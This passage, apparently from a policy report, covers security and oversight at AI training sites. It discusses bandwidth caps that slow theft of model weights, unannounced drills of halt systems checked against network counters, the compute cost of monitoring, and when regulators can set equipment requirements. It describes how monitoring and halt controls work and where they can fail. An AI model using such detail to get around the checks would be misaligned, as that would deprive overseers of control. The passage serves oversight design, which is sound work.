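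| Emergency procedures | Separate circuits for training clusters, backup power for the halt system | Named contacts and regular drills |

The limit on outgoing data can leave time to stop a theft after it has begun. At 100 megabits a second, copying the trillion-parameter model would take about 22 hours instead of 13 minutes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying, and staff may take another 30 minutes to decide what to do. By then, a thief held to the slower speed would have copied less than 5 percent of the model, rather than finishing before the alert.

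Drills are worth including because a halt system can fail when it is needed, as OpenAI's did. An inspector could give the operator an unannounced order to stop a harmless test job, then compare the operator's log with the network counters. If the two don't match, the log is unreliable or the job did not stop.

Monitoring also takes chips. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely by type of work. If monitored inference used 500 megawatts of a one-gigawatt campus, monitoring would need about another 100 megawatts. A developer can order enough chips for this if it learns of the requirement early. Once the site has opened, it has to take them from paying customers or research.

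An authority can still set requirements for meters and network equipment after ground-breaking, unlike many other conditions. If the first building draws power in month 12 and takes five months to fit out, the authority has about seven months to decide what it wants there, and longer for later buildings. It could write the requirements into a permit, a federal lease or a grid connection agreement, depending on which is still open.

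A legislature could require owners of existing sites to install the same equipment when they next replace their chips. If owners replace chips every four years, the last sites would comply about four years after the law took effect. Until a site complied, inspectors would have to rely mostly on the operator's own records.
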